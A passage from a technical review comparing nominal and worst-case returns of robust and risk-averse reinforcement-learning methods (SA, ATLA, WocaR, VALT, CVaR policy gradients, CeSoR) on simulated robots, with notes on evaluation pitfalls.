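Zhang and colleagues tested SA regularisation on DDPG in 2020. They trained each method 11 times and reported the agent with the median return under the strongest attack. In each cell below, the first number is the nominal return and the second is the return under that attack:

| Method | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker, ε = 0.05 | Ant, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DDPG | 3,302 / 606 | 1,870 / 790 | 1,487 / 142 |
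| DDPG, attacked on all training steps | 973 / 24 | 462 / 302 | 1,082 / −52 |
| SA, gradient search | 3,068 / 1,609 | 3,318 / 1,210 | 2,186 / 2,007 |
| SA, output bounds | 3,128 / 1,202 | 4,540 / 1,986 | 2,254 / 1,820 |

The SA penalty reduced Hopper's nominal return by 5% to 7%, but Walker's return more than doubled in one version and Ant's rose by about half. The plain agents were weak, though. In Nakanishi and colleagues' tests, a plain agent with a newer learner scored 5,866 on Walker and 6,583 on Ant, well above even the smoothed DDPG agents. The gains are therefore better evidence that smoothing compensates for poor training than that guarding against corrupted readings loses no return.

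The fall to 973 on Hopper came from a simple form of adversarial training that attacked the policy on every training step, using the policy's own critic. This training cut nominal return by 71% and left the robot more vulnerable than before. Zhang and colleagues also report agents attacked on half of the steps, but their listed nominal returns are identical to the plain agent's on all five tasks. Separately trained agents would hardly match exactly, so these results aren't evidence that milder attacks leave nominal return unchanged. With PPO as the learner, attacks on half of the steps cut Hopper's nominal return from 3,168 to 174, and attacks on all steps cut it to 6.

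SA regularisation did much better on PPO, raising the nominal return of a simulated humanoid with 376 sensor readings from 5,271 to as much as 6,624. This humanoid is hard to train, which again suggests that the regularisation raised the return by correcting poor training.

### Defences on PPO

Li and colleagues made a more uniform comparison in 2025. They trained every method 17 times on PPO and reported the median, using six kinds of attack. Their own method is BAR-PPO. The cells again show nominal return and then worst-case return over those attacks:

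| Method | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker, ε = 0.05 | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | Ant, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| SA | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| RADIAL | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
| WocaR | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
| BAR-PPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |
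| Pure worst-case training | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |

SA and BAR-PPO lost at most 7% of nominal return on any robot, and both gained on Hopper and Walker. RADIAL lost 46% on Walker and 19% on Ant, and WocaR lost 24% on Ant, so the loss depends more on which protection method is used than on whether one is used. On Hopper, all four methods beat plain PPO. The plain agent's return there varied by 638 points from episode to episode, compared with 35 for WocaR and 20 for BAR-PPO, which suggests the robot sometimes fell over under plain PPO even with true readings.

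Pure worst-case training, which maximises only the return against the strongest adversary, lost between 32% and 72% of return. On Ant, its return barely fell under attack, from 1,709 to 1,648, but SA had a higher return both with and without attacks. SA also had the higher return in both conditions on Hopper and HalfCheetah. Most of the return lost by pure worst-case training therefore brought no extra protection.

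Li and colleagues attribute this loss to training getting stuck. A learner that improves in small steps has to pass through many fragile gaits to get from a slow, safe gait to a fast, safe one, and the strongest adversary reduces the return of each fragile gait to a very low level. Small changes toward the fast gait therefore lower the return, so the learner stays with the slow one. In a problem with just two states and two actions, training from about a third of starting policies got stuck in a poor solution.

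To test this, they replaced the strongest adversary with one that looks for the largest change in the policy's actions, regardless of return. Nominal return, measured without attacks, rose by 75% on Hopper, 104% on Walker, 156% on HalfCheetah and 113% on Ant, and worst-case return rose as well. Nominal return was then higher than plain PPO's on Hopper, about 8% lower on Walker, and around 30% lower on HalfCheetah and Ant. BAR-PPO also mixes in training without attacks, which removed most of the remaining gap. Much of the loss under pure worst-case training was therefore avoidable, at least relative to plain PPO.

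### A faster robot has more to lose

Plain PPO is a fairly weak baseline on HalfCheetah. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience and gets a bonus for varying its actions, makes the same robot run almost twice as fast. Nakanishi and colleagues built their defence, VALT, on SAC.

VALT trains against an adversary without the extra simulator steps that ATLA needs. The robot's critic already estimates the return that follows each action, so VALT can use it to find the false reading that would lead to the most harmful action. One version, VALT-EPS, mixes random readings with the worst reading found by a gradient search. The other, VALT-SOFT, trains a small network to produce varied harmful readings. On HalfCheetah, both versions needed one million simulator steps, compared with ten million for ATLA.

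Nakanishi and colleagues trained each method with eight seeds, picked the median agent and ran eight kinds of attack on it. They also retrained the older defences:

| Method | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker, ε = 0.05 | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | Ant, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 3,018 / 871 | 3,895 / 540 | 5,917 / −128 | 5,628 / −404 |
| PPO with SA | 3,617 / 1,528 | 4,323 / 281 | 5,613 / 2,839 | 5,543 / 3,196 |
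| ATLA | 3,484 / 1,806 | 3,948 / 2,359 | 5,082 / 3,504 | 5,433 / 2,408 |
| PA-ATLA | 2,522 / 1,020 | 3,370 / 1,625 | 5,137 / 3,235 | 5,350 / 2,700 |
| WocaR | 3,689 / 1,575 | 4,579 / 3,791 | 4,388 / 1,566 | 5,501 / −637 |
| Plain SAC | 3,199 / 2,979 | 5,866 / 337 | 10,985 / −51 | 6,583 / −1,953 |
| SAC with SA | 3,237 / 2,947 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 6,350 / 2,026 | 6,790 / 68 |
| VALT-EPS | 3,297 / 3,212 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 6,027 / 4,647 | 6,332 / 1,487 |
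| VALT-SOFT | 3,228 / 2,986 | 5,604 / 4,981 | 5,881 / 3,584 | 6,719 / 2,757 |

The PPO rows are not perfectly comparable, since some methods used networks with memory and WocaR trained for fewer steps on every robot except Ant. Even so, ATLA and PA-ATLA lost 13% to 14% on HalfCheetah and at most 5% on Ant, far less than pure worst-case training lost in Li and colleagues' tests. All the PA-ATLA agents, and the ATLA agents in three of the four tasks, also used the SA penalty, which may have helped limit their losses.

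On SAC, the three defences changed nominal return by less than 5% on Hopper, Walker and Ant. Plain SAC was already so robust on Hopper that the defences added almost no robustness there. On HalfCheetah, they reduced nominal return by 42% to 46%. The protected SAC agents ran about as fast there as plain PPO, which had probably never learned the fast gait that protection takes away. A study that used only PPO would therefore have found almost no loss.

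The fast gait does seem to depend on accurate readings. Random, non-adversarial errors of up to ε cut plain SAC's return on HalfCheetah from 10,985 to 6,411. This fits the idea that protection reduces fine control, though it is not a direct test. Even with these errors, plain SAC scored higher than both VALT agents, which scored 5,900 and 5,798 under the same conditions. On Ant, the same kind of noise cut plain SAC's return from 6,583 to 996, but VALT-SOFT still scored 6,552, so protection did not lower return under noise there.

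Nakanishi and colleagues also varied how much of VALT-SOFT's experience on HalfCheetah came from steps with false readings. More of it lowered nominal return and raised worst-case return at every step:

| Training on HalfCheetah | Nominal return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | 10,985 | −51 |
| VALT-SOFT, no experience under attack | 9,083 | 1,290 |
| VALT-SOFT, half under attack | 7,782 | 2,660 |
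| VALT-SOFT, all under attack | 6,100 | 3,329 |
| The same, with the SA penalty | 5,881 | 3,584 |

Return falls steadily as protection increases, and no setting gives most of the protection for a small part of the loss. Tuning the SA penalty on plain SAC produced a similar conflict on HalfCheetah, where no penalty weight worked well both with and without attacks, though some weight did on each of the other three robots.

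On Ant, by contrast, the penalty roughly doubled VALT-SOFT's nominal return, from 3,293, about half of plain SAC's, to 6,719, and the return varied much less between episodes. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that an adversary can't learn useful attacks on a policy that reacts erratically to Ant's 111 sensor readings. On Walker, the penalty also raised the return of a separate SAC agent, trained in turns with a PPO adversary, from 3,493 to 5,182. The penalty tended to lower the return of agents that had trained well without it. VALT-EPS fell from 7,313 to 6,027 on HalfCheetah and from 5,901 to 5,757 on Walker.

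Some defences fail outright. When Nakanishi and colleagues trained VALT-EPS's critic to assume an adversary but updated the policy as if there were none, its nominal return on Ant fell to 3. The critic probably grew more and more pessimistic about attacks that the policy never learned to handle. WocaR's training collapsed similarly when they adapted it to SAC.

### Learning the weight of the penalty

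All the penalty methods above need a weight that someone has to choose. The September 2026 study *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* lets training adjust it. The designer sets a tolerance η, the largest fraction of nominal return that an attack may destroy. After each round of experience, the weight λ changes to

max(0, λ + ν(C − η|J|))

where J is the current nominal return, C is an estimated upper bound on the drop under attack, and ν is a small step size. The weight grows while the estimated drop is above the tolerance and shrinks once it is below. RaC-SA estimates the drop with the SA formula and RaC-Radial with one based on RADIAL. A third version, RaC-Mono, instead requires that worst-case return never fall from one update to the next.

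The experiments used PPO, three training seeds and 2,328 attackers for each method and robot, far more than earlier work. They left out Ant. The reported agents are the best under attack from a search over settings, so they are not typical runs:

| Method | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker, ε = 0.05 | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR without SA | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 | 5,666 / −89 |
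| WocaR with SA | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 | 4,786 / 4,397 |
| SA | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 | 4,903 / 3,796 |
| RaC-SA | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 | 4,983 / 4,802 |
| RADIAL with SA | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 | 5,272 / 4,614 |
| RaC-Radial | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 | 5,903 / 3,728 |
| RaC-Mono | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 | 5,335 / 4,670 |

On Walker, RaC-SA's nominal return was 6% lower than ordinary SA's, but its worst-case return was 3,465 points higher. On HalfCheetah, both returns were higher. The learned weight did not help on Hopper, where nominal return was 36% lower and return under attack was also slightly lower.

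The study included no unprotected PPO agent, so the full loss is unknown. WocaR without the SA penalty is a rough substitute on Walker and HalfCheetah, because attacks there removed nearly all of its return. Compared with WocaR's, RaC-SA's return was 10% lower on Walker and 12% lower on HalfCheetah, while RaC-Radial's was 13% lower on Walker and 4% higher on HalfCheetah.

The tolerance was a poor guide to the drop that attacks caused. The RaC-SA agent on Walker trained with a tolerance of 10% but lost 33% of its return under the strongest attack. On Hopper the tolerance was 20% and the drop was 53%, while on HalfCheetah the tolerance was 50% and the drop was only 4%. Training controls an estimate of the drop, and the practical version leaves out some terms of the bound and caps λ, so training can end with the requirement unmet. The method also replaces one setting with three others (the tolerance,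 the step size and the cap) that still need a search.

### How large is the loss?

Defences caused no consistent loss on Hopper. Nominal return rose in most comparisons with an unprotected PPO or SAC agent. The main exceptions were PA-ATLA, pure worst-case training and the simple adversarial training of 2020, the last of which eliminated almost all of the return. On Walker and Ant, a well-chosen defence reduced return by between 0 and about 7%. These figures come from single median agents whose returns often varied by hundreds of points, so differences of a few percent could be noise. The differences Nakanishi and colleagues report on HalfCheetah are too large to be noise, but they don't prove that no policy could be both fast and safe.

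The break-even formula gives very different attack rates for different robots and learners. If each policy faces its own strongest attack, VALT-EPS has a higher average return than plain SAC on Ant once attacks occur in about 7% of runs, but on HalfCheetah they would have to occur in 51%. With PPO as the learner, BAR-PPO breaks even on HalfCheetah at about 6%, because the plain PPO robot was much slower than the plain SAC robot and so had less speed to lose.

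## What do agents that protect against bad outcomes lose on average?

The defences so far protect a policy against a world that differs from its model, or against false readings. Even when the model is right, a policy can do badly because outcomes are random. Risk-averse agents give up some average return to make the worst outcomes less bad. On the benchmarks below, the loss needed to do this ranges from nothing to more than the ordinary agent's mean return. Many agents lost far more than they needed to because their training failed.

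### Value at risk and CVaR

In an invented example, a delivery robot can take a fast route or a safe one, and each route has ten equally likely returns:

| Route | Returns, from worst to best | Mean | Value at risk, α = 0.2 | CVaR, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | −20, 40, 80, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 105, 105 | 80 | 40 | 10 |
| Safe | 60, 65, 70, 70, 75, 75, 75, 80, 80, 80 | 73 | 65 | 62.5 |

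Value at risk at level α is the lowest return z such that the probability of getting z or less is at least α. With ten outcomes and α = 0.2, it is the second-lowest return. CVaR is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes, here the lowest two. If the worst outcome on the fast route were −200 instead of −20, its value at risk would still be 40, but its CVaR would fall to −80.

An agent that maximises mean return takes the fast route, while one that maximises CVaR at α = 0.2 takes the safe route, which lowers its mean return by 7 points and raises its CVaR by 52.5. A larger α means less caution. At α = 0.7 the safe route still has a slightly higher CVaR, 70 against 69.3, but at α = 0.8 the fast route's is higher. At α = 1, CVaR equals the mean.

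Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that maximising CVaR is equivalent to a robust optimisation problem. For a single choice of route, an adversary may make any outcome up to 1/α times as likely as it really is. With α = 0.2, the limit is five times, so the adversary puts all the probability on the two worst outcomes.

A robust designer guards against the altered model because it might be true, whereas a risk-averse designer can believe the original probabilities. If those probabilities are right, the mean already counts every bad outcome as often as it occurs, so the risk-averse policy can't do better on average than one that maximizes the mean, however long it runs. It makes sense only for an owner who minds one very bad run more than several that are slightly worse than usual, or who suspects that bad outcomes are more common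 than the model predicts.

### Two ways to train a risk-averse agent

The older way is the CVaR policy gradient. The agent runs a batch of N episodes, keeps the αN episodes with the worst returns and discards the rest. Each kept episode gets the weight

(R − q) / (αN)

where R is its return and q is the value at risk estimated from the batch. The update then changes the probability of the actions in that episode in proportion to the weight. Since R is at most q, the weights are never positive, so the agent learns to avoid what it did in its worst episodes. Nothing directly reinforces what it did in its best ones.

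With α = 0.05 and 400 episodes, the update uses the 20 episodes with the lowest returns and wastes the other 380. Greenberg and colleagues call this problem blindness to success, because the method discards successful episodes whether they came from luck or from a good strategy.

Training can also stop altogether if the worst episodes all have the same return, because R then equals q in each of them, every weight is zero and the policy doesn't change. Greenberg and colleagues proved that training is very unlikely to escape this state when the tied episodes make up much more than a fraction α of the total. For example, if a quarter of episodes tie for the worst return, α is 0.05 and each batch has 400 episodes, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million.

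The newer method uses a distributional critic, which predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of its mean. Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, had the critic produce 51 sample returns for each state and action. They sorted the samples, averaged the lower part and trained the actor to choose actions that raise this average. The critic can learn from every episode, but the actor's updates still use only the low returns.

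Distributional agents often don't maximise the CVaR of the whole episode. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) cites counterexamples from 2022 in which an agent picks the action with the best CVaR at every step and still ends up with the wrong policy. The right amount of caution depends on how much reward the agent has already collected in the episode. An agent that is far ahead can reasonably take a risk that would be reckless at the start, but a critic that estimates only future returns can't distinguish the two situations.

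Mean return can therefore drop either because the policy that optimizes CVaR has a lower mean return, or because training failed to find that policy.

### Most of the loss in a maze came from failed training

Greenberg and colleagues' Guarded Maze makes it possible to separate the two causes. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The average loss to the guard is therefore 6.4 points per episode, less than the agent loses through the extra steps on the long path. As a result, the short path has the best mean, but the long path has the best CVaR at α = 0.05.

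| Agent | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Ordinary distributional agent | 3 | −73 |
| CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| Distributional agent, CVaR in training and use | −32 | −32 |
| Distributional agent, CVaR in use only | −32 | −39 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

The CVaR policy gradient lost 36 points of mean return. CeSoR, Greenberg and colleagues' own method, found the long path and lost only 2. So about 2 of the 36 points come from the objective, and the other 34 from failed training. Comparing only the first and third rows would greatly overstate how much mean return an agent has to give up to avoid the guard.

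The failed agent reached neither the target nor the guard, so it scored −32 every time. Early in training, up to half of the episodes in a batch reached the target by the long path, but none of these were ever among the worst 5%. After about ten updates, the worst episodes in most batches all scored −32, and learning stopped.

CeSoR starts training with α = 1, so that the agent also learns from its successful episodes, and lowers α to the target over the first 80% of training. It also makes the simulator produce difficult episodes more often, for instance with more guards or higher payments, and reweights the episodes to correct for this. Both changes were necessary. With only the gradual α, the agent took the short path, and with only the harder episodes, it still didn't learn from its successes. The method needs a simulator whose conditions the designer can control, and many real systems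 don't have one.

The guard is present in 20% of episodes. If that figure were above about 26%, the long path would also have the better mean, based on the rounded scores. An owner unsure how often the guard is present might choose the long path for that reason alone.

The cap on step penalties makes inaction look better than it should, since an agent that wanders forever loses at most 32 points. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) removed the cap, so an agent that never arrives loses about 160 points, far worse than the ordinary short-path policy's CVaR of −54. Even so, none of six training runs with the CVaR policy gradient reached the target. A PPO version found the long path in two runs of six, took the short path in one and never arrived in the other three. Nine of the twelve agents trained to avoid bad outcomes therefore had worse ones than an agent that ignored risk.

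The CVaR policy gradient failed less severely in Greenberg and colleagues' server-allocation task, which used α = 0.01. The agent pays for servers and for the time users wait, and demand suddenly peaks in about one episode in 72. The CVaR policy gradient kept eight servers running at all times, while CeSoR usually ran five and added more when demand peaked. CeSoR's mean cost was 7% higher than the ordinary agent's, and its CVaR cost was 44% lower. The reported percentages imply that the CVaR policy gradient raised the mean cost by about 60% and cut the CVaR cost by only about a third.

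On a driving task, also with α = 0.01, the agent had to follow an erratic car closely without hitting it. The CVaR policy gradient stayed too far back and had a worse CVaR than the ordinary agent. CeSoR improved the CVaR by 28% and avoided the ordinary agent's rare collisions. Greenberg and colleagues don't say how many training runs each of these results is based on, so the sizes of the gains are less certain than the failures, which later papers reproduced.

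### Learning from all the episodes

Later methods try to use the discarded episodes without control over the simulator. Luo and colleagues mix two policies:

π = w·π′ + (1 − w)·πₙ

The ordinary policy πₙ learns from every episode, π′ is trained for CVaR, and the weight w depends on the state. In most states a cautious driver and an ordinary one do the same thing, so π′ has to take over only near danger. πₙ also moves the agent towards the goal, so the worst episodes no longer all have the same return.

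The experiments used ten training runs per method. Simulated HalfCheetah and Ant robots, with α = 0.2, were rewarded for moving away from the starting point in either direction, but one side also had large random rewards. The CVaR policy gradient stayed close to the start, while the mixture ran in the safe direction. On a lunar lander with α = 0.1, the mixture landed on the safe side more often than an ordinary agent, with a comparable mean return. On the simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart, the CVaR policy gradient achieved a high return and stayed out of the noisy region.

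Mead and colleagues keep every episode but cap its return at a value C, then maximise the mean of the capped returns. They prove that this gives the CVaR-optimal policy if C equals that policy's value at risk. In the delivery example, the safe route's value at risk is 65. With returns capped at 65, the fast route averages 54 and the safe route 64.5, so maximising the capped mean leads to the safe route while using all ten outcomes.

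Return Capping found the long path in all six runs on the uncapped maze. Its weakness is that the right value for the cap, C, depends on a policy the agent hasn't found yet. The method estimates C during training and needs a minimum value for it. In both mazes, setting that minimum to the theoretically correct value worked worst, because agents settled on the short path before they discovered the long one.

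CVaR is the average of all the values at risk below level α, and an agent can learn those values step by step from all its data. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, therefore add this second form of CVaR to the training objective. They report large improvements over the CVaR policy gradient and consistently better results than other existing methods. The classical exact method for CVaR adds the running total of rewards to the state and rewards the agent only when the episode ends, which makes learning slow. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, present a version that gives a reward at every step, and they prove that the calculation converges.

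Better training should reduce the avoidable part of the loss, but the newer papers often give little information about how much mean return is still lost. Mead and colleagues plot only CVaR. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026), which applies CVaR to tree search, sets out to measure lower-tail returns, the frequency of catastrophes and the accuracy of its risk estimates, but does not include mean return in its stated questions.

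### How much loss does the objective itself require?

Some of the missing means can be calculated from the rules of the tasks. In Mead and colleagues' betting game, a player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning the amount staked. Betting everything each time gives the best mean, a gain of 252 tokens, but the player goes broke in 74% of games, so the CVaR at α = 0.2 is −16.

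If bets can be of any size, the best possible CVaR is 7.5. The policy that achieves this ends with about 46.5 tokens if it wins at least four of the six bets, and with nothing otherwise. Its mean gain is 26 tokens, about 90% less than the reckless player's. Mead and colleagues' CVaR policy gradient learned to bet almost nothing, so its CVaR and mean gain were both close to zero. It gave up 252 tokens of mean gain, of which 226 were due to maximizing CVaR and 26 to failed training, the reverse of the pattern in the Guarded Maze.

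In their version of the lunar lander, landing on the right earns a random bonus with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 100. The bonus averages about −70 in the worst fifth of cases. If the landings are otherwise equally good, a lander that always goes left therefore gives up 70 points of mean return and gains about 70 points of CVaR compared with one that always goes right.

These trades appear below with the two that Greenberg and colleagues measured. The first figure in each cell belongs to the ordinary policy and the second to the risk-averse one:

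| Task | α | Mean | CVaR | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded Maze | 0.05 | 4 to 2 | −63 to −7 | Measured |
| Server allocation | 0.01 | Cost up 7% | Cost down 44% | Measured |
| Grid version of the maze | 0.2 | 4 to −4 | −40 to −4 | Calculated |
| Lunar lander with bonus | 0.2 | Down 70 | Up about 70 | Calculated |
| Betting game | 0.2 | 252 to 26 | −16 to 7.5 | Calculated |

A smaller α doesn't always mean a larger loss. The two tasks with the smallest α had some of the best trade-offs, because in both the danger was rare and the agent could avoid it with a moderate loss of reward. In the betting game, the risk and the profit come from the same bets, so no policy can avoid the risk and keep the profit.

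The size of the loss depends largely on how the benchmark is designed. Luo and colleagues' lander offered a bonus with a mean of zero, so landing on the safe side didn't lower the average return. The comparable mean return they report shows that their training worked, but not that caution has no effect on average return in general. Mead and colleagues added the 70 points so that the safest policy would differ from the one with the highest mean return. On that harder version, the mixture method learned the ordinary policy, probably because the best landing side differed between the two halves of the mixture. Return Capping learned to land on the left without excessive caution, while the PPO version of the CVaR policy gradient also landed on the left but stayed very conservative.

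### Risk-averse agents with a higher mean

Like a robust policy, a risk-averse agent can have a higher mean return than an ordinary agent that trained badly. Singh and colleagues found several such cases when they used a distributional critic to train walking and running robots. They used five seeds and added random noise to the motor commands only during testing. On BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, every risk-averse setting had a higher average return than the ordinary agent, even without noise. One risk-averse setting was best at every noise level on HalfCheetah, and another was the most robust on Walker with and without noise.

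These agents were only mildly cautious. The best setting averaged over the lowest 90% of predicted returns on HalfCheetah and the lowest 50% on Walker. (Singh and colleagues number their levels in the opposite direction, with 0 meaning no risk aversion.) The best setting differed between robots, so someone who had to choose it in advance might have gained less.

One likely explanation is that if an ordinary robot falls often, preventing falls improves its average return as well as its worst returns. *RAMAC* (2025) gives this explanation for a similar result on a Walker task, with agents trained from a fixed log of past behaviour. Settings that put more weight on the worst outcomes raised both CVaR and mean return, apparently because disastrous episodes were common. The comparison used the best-scoring checkpoint of each run, which inflates the scores of every setting. Critics also tend to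 overestimate returns, so leaving out their highest predictions may correct that error instead of adding caution.

A constraint on risk gave more mixed results. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, had agents maximise mean reward while keeping the CVaR of safety violations below a limit. They compared these agents with plain PPO, which had no limit at all:

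| Navigation task | Reward, PPO | Reward, with limit | Violations, PPO | Violations, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 24.29 | 2.58 | 151 | 0 |
| Circle | 60.18 | 39.19 | 207 | 0 |
| Goal | 21.89 | 13.56 | 45 | 0 |
| Push | 0.93 | 2.42 | 38 | 0 |

The limit eliminated violations on all four tasks. It reduced reward by 89% on Button, 35% on Circle and 38% on Goal, but more than doubled it on Push, where plain PPO had earned almost nothing. Each figure is an average over only the last ten episodes.

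These losses are weak evidence about the effect of CVaR itself. On these tasks, each step either has a violation or doesn't. If 1% of steps have one, the CVaR over the worst 10% of steps is 1% divided by 10%, or 0.1. A limit on CVaR is then the same as a stricter limit on the average violation rate, and an agent with an equally strict average limit would face the same trade-off. Comparing against PPO without any limit can't separate the effect of CVaR from the effect of a stricter limit.

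### A walking robot with adjustable caution

In *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023) trained a controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal that lets an operator change the robot's caution while it walks. The critic predicts a distribution of returns, and the risk setting determines how much weight each part of the distribution gets. Besides CVaR, they used the Wang metric, which shifts weight towards bad outcomes without ignoring good ones. At a setting of 1, the worst tenth of outcomes gets 39% of the weight and the best tenth about 1%. Negative settings favour good outcomes and make the robot seek risk. During training, the setting changes at random and the policy receives it as an input.

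Using a distributional critic barely lowered the average return. With risk aversion switched off, the method averaged 27.62 in simulation, compared with 27.86 for PPO, over ten trained policies each. Any larger loss at a cautious setting would come from the risk aversion.

On a simulated obstacle course, the risk-averse robot walked slowly and got down steep 25 cm steps safely on every attempt, while the risk-seeking robot walked faster but fell on most attempts. At a 55 cm high barrier, the risk-seeking robot always tried to climb and usually succeeded, but the risk-averse one never tried. The risk-averse robot also didn't step into an 85 cm deep pit, where the risk-seeking one often crashed.

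Mean return is a poor measure of this kind of loss. A robot that will not attempt the barrier loses a few seconds if there is another route, but fails the whole mission if there isn't. Schneider and colleagues plotted return, falls and speed error against the risk setting, but they ran only one training run per method, which is too few to estimate the trade-off reliably.

They also ran the policy on a real ANYmal, where the robot's behaviour at steps of different heights changed with the risk setting, so the adjustable caution carries over to hardware. The operator can limit the loss by having the robot walk fast up a ramp and then switching it to the cautious setting for the stairs. The shortest route through the simulated course needs both settings, so the operator or a planning program has to recognise each obstacle before the robot reaches it.

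## Which evaluation practices hide or inflate the cost?

The performance lost to robustness is the difference between two nominal returns, so an error in either one changes it. Evaluation choices can have large effects. Switching to a stronger attack cut one protected robot's return from 3,765 to 220, and the best training run of one method scored 58% higher than its median run. Weak baselines, weak attacks, averaging over altered robots and reporting the best run tend to make the loss look smaller than it is. Very wide test ranges, short training and selecting runs by their return under attack tend to make it look larger.

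### Weak baselines

A badly trained ordinary policy has a low nominal return, so using it as the baseline makes the measured performance loss from robustness too small or even negative. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) show how much baseline tuning can matter in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*. They repeated a 2018 comparison on HalfCheetah in which SAC had beaten DDPG. Neither learner is a robust method, but robust studies use both as baselines. With settings tuned for HalfCheetah and 30 runs per learner, DDPG did as well as SAC, and probably better, when neither began with random exploration.

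Starting with 10,000 random steps improved both SAC and DDPG considerably. SAC needed these steps to reach its published average, but the 2018 paper did not mention them. Patterson and colleagues also found a possible software bug that may have put DDPG at a serious disadvantage in the original experiments.

DDPG was the baseline for some of the largest gains credited to robust training, including the 2020 gain on Walker, and tuning DDPG better might have removed much of those gains. Designers usually know their own method far better than the baseline. They also need only one good setting to show that a new method works, but must try many to show that an old one fails.

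In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) trained standard learners with default settings on a lunar lander and a highway-driving task. Their robustness score is roughly the average return over attack strengths from 0 to 0.05, divided by the return without an attack. PPO trained poorly on the lander, with a best reward of 122.5 against DQN's 273.4, yet it scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack. A score above 1 means the attacks improved its return. They warn that this isn't genuine robustness, because small disturbances sometimes help a weak policy.

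On the highway task, PPO scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and every defence. A policy that always chose the same action would produce this result. Defending such a policy doesn't lower its score, but only because its actions don't depend on sensor readings.

### Averages over very wide ranges

Zouitine and colleagues report average and worst-case returns over robots with altered masses and friction, but no nominal returns. Ant's torso has a reference mass of 0.33 and was tested from 0.1 to 3.0, about nine times the reference. The two leg masses vary even more. If a simulator draws all three masses uniformly from their ranges, the chance that all three are within 50% of their reference values is about one in 33,000.

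The average return over this set therefore reveals almost nothing about the unaltered Ant, even for domain randomization, which nearly tripled it.

Mohan and colleagues' score has a similar problem because it mixes returns with and without attacks. On the highway task, the attacks did not lower SAC's score, but averaging the last three sensor readings cut it to about 0.54, and a detector that replaces suspicious readings cut it to about 0.16. Since the attacks did no harm, nearly all of this loss must come from the defences. On the lunar lander, the attacks also did damage, so the loss due to the defences can't be determined from the score.

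Training on a wide range increases the nominal loss, even though averaging results over such a range hides it. A randomized learner with five million steps gets about 5,000 full-length episodes, so it would probably never train on an Ant with all three masses within 50% of the reference, and its nominal return would probably be lower. A designer who expects masses to vary by 20% could train on a much narrower range and lose less. In the one-state controller from the opening section, widening the range raised the nominal loss from 0.2% to 35%.

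A very wide range exaggerates both the benefit of protection and the loss, so the break-even probability may be too high or too low.

Simulated disturbances can also change unrealistically fast. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, note that a standard adversary could make the wind blow hard to the southeast at one step and to the northwest at the next. A policy that guards against such reversals may be too conservative. The researchers therefore limit how much the disturbance can change between steps, usually to a fifth of its maximum size.

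### Attacks that miss the worst case

An adversary with this extra limit has fewer options, so its best attack can't do more harm than the best attack of an adversary without it. Yet when Liang and colleagues trained attackers against WocaR, the attackers did more damage under a tight limit and less as the limit was loosened. The less restricted attackers evidently missed the most harmful attacks available to them, probably because they had more possibilities to search.

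Mohan and colleagues' lunar lander results show a similar failure. An attack that took a single large step cut DQN's score to 0.793, while one that searched for the most harmful reading in ten small steps cut it only to 0.848. The ten-step attack should do at least as much damage as the single-step one. Both attacks try to increase an error measure computed from the policy's outputs rather than directly lower the return, so neither reliably finds the worst case.

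A weak attack doesn't change the nominal return, but it makes the protected policy look safer than it is. The owner then seems to get a lot of protection for a small nominal loss. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, tested three defences on Ant with two trained adversaries. One, SA-RL, is the type that ATLA trains against, and the other, PA-AD, is the type that PA-ATLA trains against:

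| Defence | No attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA | 5,359 | 3,765 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 3,694 | 2,986 |
| WocaR | 5,596 | 3,822 | 3,164 |

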